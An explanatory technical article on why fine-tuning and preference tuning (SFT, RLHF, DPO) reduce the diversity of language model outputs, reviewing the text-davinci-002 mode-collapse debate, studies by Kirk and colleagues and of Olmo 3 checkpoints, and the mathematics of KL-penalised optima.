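*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), published by the AI safety company Conjecture and written by a researcher who uses the name janus, reported that OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 concentrated its probability on 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF", but janus added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used the same human feedback data in a slightly different way, fine-tuning the model on answers that people rated highly, which is a form of SFT. Janus's observations still stood, but as evidence about SFT.

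*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply that also came out of Conjecture, compared three related models. These were code-davinci-002, which is a base model, text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The comparison used the entropy of the next token:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of token *i*. If a model gives each of the 101 integers the same probability, the entropy is 4.6. If it gives 97 a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.8.

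On janus's original prompt, the RLHF model did not settle on 97. On a similar prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, but the comparison is weaker because text-davinci-002 apparently tended not to answer with a plain number. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. Janus had also described a story that text-davinci-002 kept ending with someone leaving. But davinci, an older OpenAI model, ended it that way in six out of ten attempts at a low temperature of 0.3, so some of the repetition may have come from the prompt.

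Four prompts are very few, and next-token entropy can miss similarities that readers notice. One commenter recalled researcher Paul Christiano's example of a model that ended every story with a wedding party. Such a model may have many plausible choices for each next word yet always reach the same ending. The commenter suggested comparing the embeddings of whole texts. The person who replied had already tried this but gave up because similar texts had embeddings that were far apart.

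The reply also gave a reason to expect less collapse from RLHF than from SFT. The KL penalty limits how much an RLHF model's entropy can fall, and ordinary SFT has no such penalty. But this limit is loose. If a model always gives an answer that its reference model gives 1% of the time, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. With a beta of 0.05, the penalty subtracts only 0.23 from the reward. Kirk and colleagues, who used that value of beta, found that a stronger penalty made their model's summaries even less varied. The reply's author conceded that the bound might be too loose to matter, and later added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy after RLHF.

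### What RLHF removed after SFT

Kirk and colleagues ran a better test in 2023, because they knew how each model had been trained and they scored whole summaries rather than single tokens. They compared SFT models with RLHF models further trained from them.

With LLaMA 7B, RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity in both wording and meaning. The across-input loss was much smaller, and NLI diversity did not differ clearly on either measure. Kirk and colleagues also give exact scores for their OPT models, which they trained on parts of the Reddit data. These are the scores for the largest one:

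| OPT with 6.7 billion parameters | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Per-input, wording (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Per-input, meaning (embedding distance) | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Per-input, NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 |
| Across-input, wording (EAD) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across-input, meaning (embedding distance) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Across-input, NLI | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen copies of a summary with no internal repetition would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06. This RLHF model scored 0.07, so it wrote almost the same summary every time, even at a temperature of 1. The four smaller RLHF models were a little more varied, with embedding distances of 0.12 to 0.15, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for their SFT versions. Across the five sizes, RLHF removed 69% to 87% of the diversity in meaning.

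These figures may exaggerate how much diversity RLHF removes from a better model. Kirk and colleagues note that the OPT models performed worse in general than LLaMA. OPT's per-input NLI diversity, which is below 0 when entailments outweigh contradictions, also collapsed, whereas LLaMA's hardly changed. Near-identical summaries entail one another, so LLaMA's summaries probably remained more varied than OPT's.

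The evidence for a loss across inputs is weaker. Kirk and colleagues believe theirs is the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike. In the smallest OPT model, the across-input embedding distance fell from 0.73 to 0.63, but it fell by only 0.02 to 0.05 in the middle three sizes and didn't change in the largest. With LLaMA, best-of-16 sampling was about as varied across inputs as SFT, or more so, in wording and meaning. Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as RLHF, so selection by the reward model can't be the whole cause of the across-input loss.

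In initial tests on the AlpacaFarm models, which follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect the problem was their metrics, which other researchers had designed for much shorter texts. Alternatively, the SFT model may have lost most of its variety by learning to imitate answers from a single model, text-davinci-003 (the RLHF model from the forum dispute), which would have left little for RLHF to remove. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the base model's diversity, so their results can't show whether this happened.

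### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues did include a base model in their 2026 study of Olmo 3. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the end of each stage. The study covers 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, from three lines of training that begin with the same base model:

- Think models reason in writing before they answer. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
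- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without written reasoning. They then went through the same two further stages, with partly different preference pairs for DPO.
- RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different rewards for different versions.

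The reinforcement learning here mainly rewards results that a program can verify, such as the answer to a maths problem, and has no KL penalty. It is not RLHF, so DPO is the only form of preference tuning in the study.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, maths, story writing and questions on contested topics. They removed the written reasoning and scored only the final answers. The table gives the average diversity in meaning, measured by embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's. The last column is the change in percentage points from the checkpoint where that stage of training began.

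| Checkpoint | Starting point | Diversity left | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Think, after SFT | Base | 38% | −62 |
| Think, after DPO | Think after SFT | 34% | −4 |
| Think, finished | Think after DPO | 38% | +4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | Think after SFT | 62% | +24 |
| Instruct, after DPO | Instruct after SFT | 39% | −23 |
| Instruct, finished | Instruct after DPO | 34% | −5 |
| RL-Zero, six models | Base | 93% | −7 |

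The Instruct SFT stage restored 24 points of diversity. The Instruct line branched off after the Think SFT stage, when the model had already lost 62 points. Karouzos and colleagues report Instruct SFT as a loss of 38 points because they compare it with the base model.

The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Diversity fell especially far on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, where both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's. Temperature doesn't explain the losses, because using the base model's recommended settings would have raised its average distance to 0.37 and made the losses slightly larger.

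NLI diversity changed much less, from an average of 1.03 in the base model to 0.93 in the Think model and 0.86 in the Instruct model. Diversity in wording, measured by EAD, rose from an average of 0.43 to 0.58 in both lines. Kirk and colleagues found a fall instead, but they compared RLHF with an SFT model rather than a base model, and a base model's repetitiveness can lower its EAD.

### How much depends on the training examples?

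SFT had opposite effects in the two lines. Training on examples from two reasoning models removed most of the base model's diversity, and a further round on other examples restored some of it. If all the examples approach a kind of question the same way, the model will probably learn only that approach. Karouzos and colleagues therefore conclude that where diversity disappears depends on the composition of the training data, not on the method alone.

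The loss was also large on tasks that the training data hardly covered. Karouzos and colleagues searched Think's SFT data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in the test prompts. Such runs covered 21.5% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but none of PRISM. Yet the SFT stage removed 73% of diversity on HumanEval and 75% on PRISM. This suggests that the model learned a general way of answering, and that memorised test questions weren't the main cause of the loss.

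The same researchers' pseudo-labelling experiments give cleaner evidence, because there the variety of Llama's news summaries fell sharply when only the SFT examples changed.

The training data may also explain why DPO removed 23 points of diversity from the Instruct line but only 4 from the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think had little diversity left to lose. Results on individual tasks mostly support this. After SFT, the Instruct model still had 91% of the base model's diversity on CRUXEval, which asks what a short program will output, and DPO then removed 63 points. On HumanEval, the same model had only 27% left after SFT, and DPO removed 4 points.

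The low starting point may not explain everything. DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity, but more than a third of Instruct's. This comparison is imperfect because even paraphrases have some distance between them, so the score can't fall to zero. The two lines also used different preference pairs, and Instruct's may have narrowed the model more. Instruct had about 260,000 pairs, compared with 200,000 for Think, and they included longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

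DPO sometimes increases diversity. It slightly increased Think's diversity on three maths and programming tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37 points. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers made the model rely more on its most common way of solving these problems.

### What the Olmo comparison can't separate

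The Think and Instruct lines weren't designed as an experiment, and they differ in several ways. The Instruct examples came from other models, left out written reasoning and included function calling, in which a model calls another program to carry out a task. Any of these differences could have restored some diversity. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model on new examples of any kind could also have done so.

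This makes the study's sensible advice to avoid copying from only one or two models less certain than it sounds, because nobody varied the number of teachers while keeping everything else fixed. The study's named sources for the Instruct data are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, all from one developer, whereas Think's two teachers came from two developers. The important difference might therefore be the kind of answer, not the number of models that wrote it.

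Broader data did not preserve more diversity on every task. Karouzos and colleagues also write that Think lost more than Instruct at the SFT stage on all 15 tasks, but in their detailed results Instruct lost more on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions (51% against 45%), and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users (61% against 52%). The two were practically equal on HumanEval.

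The two lines finished with similar diversity, 38% and 34% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues infer that data affects when diversity reaches its lowest point but not how low it falls. Two lines are too few to establish this, especially when one branches off from the other and they share much of their later training. All the models also come from one family and are the same size. A line that began with SFT on varied human writing might have kept much more diversity.

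### Reinforcement learning without SFT

The RL-Zero models may have kept 93% of their diversity because training changed them little, so the figure doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A model judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as expected if the stories were no better.

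In some cases, diversity rose along with performance. One version, rewarded for following instructions, met every requirement on 60% of IFEval prompts, up from 45%, and its embedding distance on those prompts rose from 0.35 to 0.40. Another, rewarded for working programs and trained for longer, solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its embedding distance rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44, although failed programs account for much of that diversity.

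The average also hides some large losses. On Alpaca, three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's diversity. One was rewarded for programs, one for following instructions and one for a general mix of tasks. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow a model's answers without any SFT or DPO beforehand.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the type of reward predicts how much diversity is lost. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, one of the versions rewarded for working programs kept 88%, and the version rewarded for maths fell in between. However, the 99% depends heavily on CRUXEval, where that model's diversity doubled. Without this task, its average is about 93%, roughly the same as the maths version's. The results are some evidence that rewards for working programs narrow a model more than the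 other rewards do, but little evidence for a full ranking.

### Does written reasoning make answers more alike?

Think models reason before they answer, and this could make their answers more uniform. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave each Think model an empty reasoning section, so that it went straight to the answer. If the written reasoning were responsible, diversity should have recovered without further training. They conclude that it didn't, and that the loss of diversity came from changes training had made to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

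This holds for most tasks but not for summaries. For the finished Think model, the average embedding distance on the other twelve tasks was 0.118 with reasoning and 0.118 without it. On the three summary tasks, it rose considerably:

| Summaries of | Base model | Think with reasoning | Think without reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit posts | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| News (CNN and Daily Mail) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
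| News (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Removing the reasoning restored most of the lost diversity in summaries of Reddit posts. The model's weights therefore still allowed fairly varied summaries, and the written reasoning helped narrow them.

But the summaries also became much worse. Their win rate against the reference summaries fell from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts, from 98% to 50% on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 96% to 74% on XSum. On Reddit the model did worse than the base model, which won 26%. Some of the added diversity may come from different kinds of bad summary. Accuracy also fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 points on HumanEval, without any gain in diversity. Turning off the reasoning is therefore a poor way to get more varied answers, even where it raises the diversity score.

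These models had learned to reason before answering, so the test put them in an unfamiliar situation. The study also compared only final answers, so the test can't show whether the reasoning varied. Two solutions to a maths problem could end with the same short explanation after quite different attempts.

### Why studies blame different stages

Karouzos and colleagues describe earlier studies that reached conflicting conclusions about which stage of training reduces diversity. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) studied stories and found the steepest loss at DPO. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss in creative tasks to the stage that trains on a reward. Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT, which improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that SFT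 had little effect on diversity.

Part of the disagreement comes from where each comparison starts. Kirk and colleagues started with an SFT model, so they couldn't measure any diversity that SFT had already removed. A study that compares only a base model with a finished one can measure the total loss but can't assign it to a stage. The forum dispute had both problems, because OpenAI had published too little about its training for researchers to be sure which stages they were comparing.

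The order of the stages also matters, because the stage that first narrows a model's answers leaves less diversity for later stages to remove and so appears to cause most of the loss. Kirk and colleagues' SFT models learned from the summaries that accompanied many different Reddit posts, which may have preserved much variety for RLHF to remove. Olmo's Think line learned from two models and had lost most of its diversity before preference tuning began. So RLHF may well be the main cause of lost diversity in one training process and SFT in another.

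The loss of diversity also depends on the preference-tuning method. In the robustness experiments on Llama, PPO and DPO each removed about half of the SFT model's variety on news, but GRPO removed only about a quarter.

Some of the measured loss may come from how researchers prompt a model. Developers usually train chat models with a chat template, a fixed format with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. *The Price of Format* (Yun et al., 2025) reports that such templates reduce diversity. Researchers who use a template for the tuned model but plain text for the base model may mistake an effect of the template for an effect of training. Testing the tuned model with and without its template would help separate the two.

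*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) also found that base models did better than aligned models at tasks that need either quality. This is close to what janus observed with the random integers. But a comparison between base and aligned models covers the whole tuning process, so it is better evidence that tuning as a whole reduces variety than that RLHF in particular does.

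## Why does optimising a preference score narrow the outputs?

Preference tuning narrows a model's answers partly because of its objective. A model that maximises a preference score does best by always giving the top-scoring answer, and a KL penalty of the usual strength does little to prevent this. The data can narrow the answers further, because annotators tend to favour familiar text and many example answers come from only a few models. However, when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, their model's summaries became less varied, which contradicts the simplest version of this theory.

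### Reward alone favours a single answer

Without a KL penalty, the quantity to maximise for one prompt is the average reward:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$$

A model's average reward can't exceed the reward of its highest-scoring answer. If answer A to the wine-stain question has a reward of 1.00 and answer B has 0.99, a model that alternates between them averages 0.995, and a model that always gives A averages 1.00. However small the difference in reward, the model with the highest average reward never gives B.

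Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this narrowing distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if training covered every possible answer and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. It therefore differs from over-optimisation, which requires errors in the reward.

If answers A and B have the same reward, the objective doesn't favour any split between them, but training can. Suppose a model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and a bad answer 10%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each answer has an adjustable score, which changes in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average here is 0.9, so A's score rises twice as fast as B's, and A's lead grows although it is no better. Barzdukas and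 colleagues' result about tied patterns of behaviour has the same cause.

Best-of-N sampling narrows answers too, without any training. If a model gives A and B equally often and the reward model scores A even slightly higher, best-of-16 returns B only when all sixteen samples are B, which happens once in 65,536 attempts.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Adding the penalty changes which model is best. For one prompt, the objective becomes

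$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find its maximum, define the distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. When this replaces *r*(*y*) in the objective, the reference model cancels out:

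$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The tuned model has no effect on the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and describes it as a known result. The best tuned model therefore takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by the exponential of reward over beta. For any two answers, *Z* cancels:

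$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, and 60% of people prefer A. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these preferences scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5. The odds of A over B in the tuned model are then 1.5<sup>1/β</sup>. When β is 1, the odds are 1.5 and A appears 60% of the time, matching the preferences. When β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, and A appears 98.3% of the time.

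The table shows how often the tuned model gives A when 51%, 60% or 80% of people prefer it:

| Beta | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 98.3% | 99.9999% |
| 0.05 | 69.0% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the general rule for two answers. If a share *p* of people prefer an answer, the optimum under RLHF or DPO gives it a probability proportional to

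$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;p^{1/\beta}$$

Developers reportedly tend to set beta between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model almost never gives the answer that a minority prefers.

The same amplification can hurt a model's performance on hard problems. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one technique and 40% use another. A model tuned on these preferences would nearly always try the majority technique, so repeated attempts would help little if only the other technique worked.

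Slocum and colleagues also expect a tuned model to pick one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when people have no strong preference between them. Whether this happens depends on beta. If 51% of people prefer one of the words, a beta of 0.01 has this effect, but with a beta of 0.1 the model would use that word only 60% of the time. If people were evenly split, tuning would not favour either word at any beta.

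These values of beta are also for rewards on the scale that the Bradley-Terry model implies. Rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing beta, so beta alone doesn't show how narrow a model's target is.

Amplifying the majority is sometimes desirable. If 60% of annotators choose the correct dose of a medicine and 40% choose a wrong one, a model should give the correct dose every time. Slocum and colleagues mention that annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this was probably random error. Exponentiating the preferences removes such errors, as a majority vote would. But it also removes real differences in taste, because the formula cannot distinguish them from errors.

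### Does the penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

Papers that use the same formula disagree about what the penalty does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model can give, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak, because it still holds when an answer's probability is one in a million and no user is likely to see it.

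Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the average reward instead, and argues that the KL term only opposes the pressure towards a single answer. The table supports this second view, since the collapse becomes more severe as the KL term gets weaker and is complete without it.

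Slocum and colleagues do identify a real limitation of the penalty, which is that it combines two aims under one weight. It can be split as follows:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

*H* is the entropy of the tuned model's answers, so the first term rewards variety. The second term rewards answers that are likely under the reference model, and on its own it would favour giving only the most likely one. A developer who raises beta to get more variety therefore also pushes the tuned model closer to the reference model's usual answers.

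Even a beta of 1 reproduces people's preferences only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. If it gives answer A 80% of the time and 60% of people prefer A, the tuned model's odds of giving A are 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1, so it gives A about 86% of the time.

### Why common settings specify a narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find two common situations in which the optimum itself is not varied. They define a varied optimum as one that gives every high-reward answer a high probability.

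One cause of narrowing is a weak KL penalty combined with unequal rewards. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 0.1, and the penalty's weight (beta) is 0.001, the tuned model becomes more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely to give the higher-scoring answer. In practice it will give only that answer, even if both are excellent.

The other situation is common in maths training, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential in the formula is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose a reference model gives Euclid's proof about prime numbers 90% of the time, another valid proof 1% and a wrong proof 9%. If the wrong proofs disappear, Euclid's share rises to 98.9% and the other valid proof's to 1.1%. Changing beta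 can't alter the 90-to-1 ratio between the valid proofs.

This second result explains why training doesn't make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones, but it doesn't explain why correct answers would become less varied. At the optimum, the balance between the two valid proofs is as uneven as it was before training. If a model rewarded only for correctness does lose variety among its correct answers, something else must be the cause, such as the advantage that ordinary training gives to whichever answer is already common.

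When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the two can cancel out. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the tuned model gives two answers equally often when

$$r(y_2)-r(y_1)=\beta\,\big(\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\big)$$

In one simulation, an answer with a reward of 0.75 was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as an answer with a reward of 1. According to the formula, training makes the two equally likely when beta is about 0.132. As predicted, the model favoured the lower-reward answer at a beta of 0.15 and the higher-reward answer at 0.10. At 0.01, the higher-reward answer would be about ten billion times as likely as the other. For this pair, variety is greatest when beta is about 0.132 and falls as beta moves away from that value in either direction.

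Some researchers hope to avoid collapse by reversing the direction of the KL penalty, so that it averages over the reference model's answers instead of the tuned model's. GX-Chen and colleagues find that this changes the formula for the optimum, but equally rewarded answers still have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, and a weak penalty can still produce a single peak.

### When training misses its target

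A model can also lose variety because training never reaches the optimum. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to how reinforcement learning approaches its target. Training with the usual penalty minimises the KL divergence from the tuned model to the target, as the equation for *J* above shows. This divergence is very large if the model often gives an answer that the target almost never gives, but it can be modest if the model leaves out some of the target's answers. A model that can't match the target exactly may therefore learn to give only some of those answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that other measures of divergence might prevent the loss, and that researchers have largely overlooked them.

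GX-Chen and colleagues answer that this problem arises only when a model is too inflexible to match the target. A flexible model trained to the optimum matches the target whichever divergence it minimises, so a narrow target produces a narrow model. Their argument assumes training reaches the optimum, but real training stops early, so the choice of divergence and the narrow target could both contribute. For prompts with a short list of possible answers, researchers could measure each cause by computing the target and comparing it with how often the trained model gives each answer.

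DPO has the same optimum as RLHF in theory, but in practice it can unexpectedly make the preferred answer less likely. Its loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected answer from 10% to 1%. The two were equally likely, and the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss improves even though the model gives the preferred answer half as often as before. The lost 14 percentage points have gone to answers outside the pair.

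*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. The probability can move to an answer with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests may weaken its refusals. The problem tends to arise when the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers are similar, and removing the pairs whose answers are most similar in this way from the training data can prevent it.

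Likelihood displacement differs from preference collapse because it changes which answers a model gives, and the displaced probability could go to one answer or to many. A DPO model could therefore become narrow either because it has reached a narrow optimum or because training has pushed probability towards an answer that nobody chose.

### Annotators who prefer familiar text

The formula turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, so any consistent bias in the preference data can have a large effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators have a typicality bias, favouring conventional text even when it is no better. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged text that was easy to process as more truthful and of higher quality.

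They use the log-probability that a base model gives an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and model the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real quality, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. If α is above zero, typical answers get extra reward.

To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5, another large base model. Both estimates had a margin of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

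Putting this biased reward into the earlier formula for the odds of two answers, and writing γ for 1 + α/β, gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\gamma}e^{(r_{\text{true}}(A)-r_{\text{true}}(B))/\beta}$$

If α is positive, γ is above 1. Among equally good answers, this works like lowering the temperature, but for whole answers instead of single tokens. The bias breaks ties in favour of whatever the reference model already gave most often. Unlike the equal rewards in maths training, it makes the probabilities of equally good answers more uneven than they were.

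The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Suppose the reference model gives answer A twice as often as an equally good answer B. With an α of 0.57 and a beta of 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the tuned model gives A 99% of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the same bias corresponds to an α of only 0.0057. γ is then about 1.06, and A's share rises from 66.7% to 67.5%. Typicality would still matter for answers that differ widely in probability, but the published estimates can't be used directly in the formula.

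The HelpSteer test also matched answers only on correctness. Typical answers may be clearer or better organised, which would give annotators good reason to call them more helpful. A stronger test would train one model on ordinary preferences and another on preferences adjusted to remove the bias, then compare how varied their answers are. If the bias is real, collecting more preferences of the same kind won't remove it, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

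### Example answers from a few models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no reward to maximise, so any narrowing it causes needs a different explanation. Its loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the examples do, and a perfectly trained model would therefore be as varied as its training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT models can be more or less varied than that data, depending on the model and dataset, so SFT has no built-in tendency towards collapse.

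Many developers now take their training examples from other language models, which have often been through preference tuning. If a teacher model recommends the same stain remover in 90% of its answers, a student that imitates it well will do so too. The losses of diversity in Llama's news summaries and in Olmo's Think line, both after SFT on answers from a few teachers, fit this explanation.

A narrow SFT model then becomes the reference model for preference tuning. Suppose it gives answer A nine times as often as B. If people have no preference between them, the KL-penalised optimum still gives A 90% of the time. If 60% of people prefer A, its share rises to 99.8% at a beta of 0.1. If 60% prefer B instead, the tuned model gives B 86% of the time. Preference tuning can therefore reverse a bias inherited from the teacher, but it balances the answers only when the preferences offset that bias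 by the right amount.

### The experiment that went the other way

Kirk and colleagues trained several versions of their LLaMA 7B summariser with different values of beta, and found that stronger penalties lowered per-input diversity and generally lowered performance as well. They had expected that they might trade some performance for diversity, because the optimum approaches the reference model as beta rises, and the reference model was much more varied than the RLHF model in their experiments.

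The result doesn't disprove the formula, which describes the end of perfect training. But it does show that a developer can't count on raising beta to restore variety. There are several possible explanations:

- **Chance.** The error bars show how much diversity varied between prompts, not between repeated training runs with the same beta. Reinforcement learning can give quite different models from run to run, so repeating each setting would be the most useful check.
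- **Incomplete training.** Kirk and colleagues trained each model for 750 steps of 256 summaries and kept 80% of its layers fixed. A model trained this way may end up far from the optimum, and a strong penalty could change the route it takes as well as the destination. If they kept the learning rate they had chosen for a beta of 0.05, it may also have been a poor choice for the other values.
- **A middle value of beta.** A stronger penalty can move probability from several rare, excellent summaries to a common, mediocre one. This would lower both performance and diversity, as in the experiment. But diversity would have to rise again at still higher values, as the tuned model approached the reference model.
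- **An inaccurate penalty.** Training estimates the KL penalty from samples, and PPO reuses each batch of answers after the model has begun to change. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, examine how to weight different versions of the penalty so that updates follow the intended objective when the answers come from an earlier version of the model. With the wrong weighting, a larger beta could strengthen an update that doesn't quite do what the formula assumes.
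- **Unstable gradients.** *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that the penalty's gradients can become enormous when the reference model is very narrow, which makes training unstable and lowers performance. The researchers demonstrated this by varying only how narrow the reference model was, but in reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations, not with language models. It fits Kirk and colleagues' case poorly, because their reference model was fairly varied.

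No one has tested these explanations directly on the summarisation models. The closest evidence concerns performance rather than diversity. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that PPO itself already limits how far each step can move the model. This could explain why changing beta has little effect, but not why diversity would fall.

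Olmo 3 showed the opposite pattern, as reinforcement learning without a KL penalty slightly increased the diversity of the Think model's answers. Many different answers can earn the full reward for a verifiable result, so the objective didn't require a single answer. In both cases, the presence or strength of the penalty poorly predicted the change in diversity.

### Is staying close to the reference model part of the goal?

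How much this matters depends partly on the penalty's purpose. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty is part of the goal. They see tuning as Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, or starting belief, about which answers are appropriate. The exponential of reward over beta is the evidence, and the KL-penalised optimum is the posterior, or revised belief.

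In the example with A and B, the prior odds are even, and a preference of 60% to 40% multiplies them by 1.5 when beta is 1. A beta of 0.1 multiplies them by 1.5 ten times, as if ten independent pieces of evidence had all favoured A. This makes sense if A and B are rival claims about a fact and annotators can be mistaken about it, but much less sense if 40% of people just like B better, because repeating the survey wouldn't change their taste.

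Korbak and colleagues see two advantages in the Bayesian reading. It explains why the objective needs a KL term, without which the model would degenerate. It also separates choosing a target from trying to reach it, so a developer can ask which of the two went wrong. They point to related methods that also minimise a divergence from a chosen target and perform about as well, but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They concede that the Bayesian reading gives little guidance on choosing settings such as beta.

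They also say the KL term is why RLHF maintains the original model's fluency and diversity. This is too optimistic at the usual settings, because their posterior has the same formula as GX-Chen and colleagues' collapsed target, and when beta is small, the evidence overwhelms the prior.

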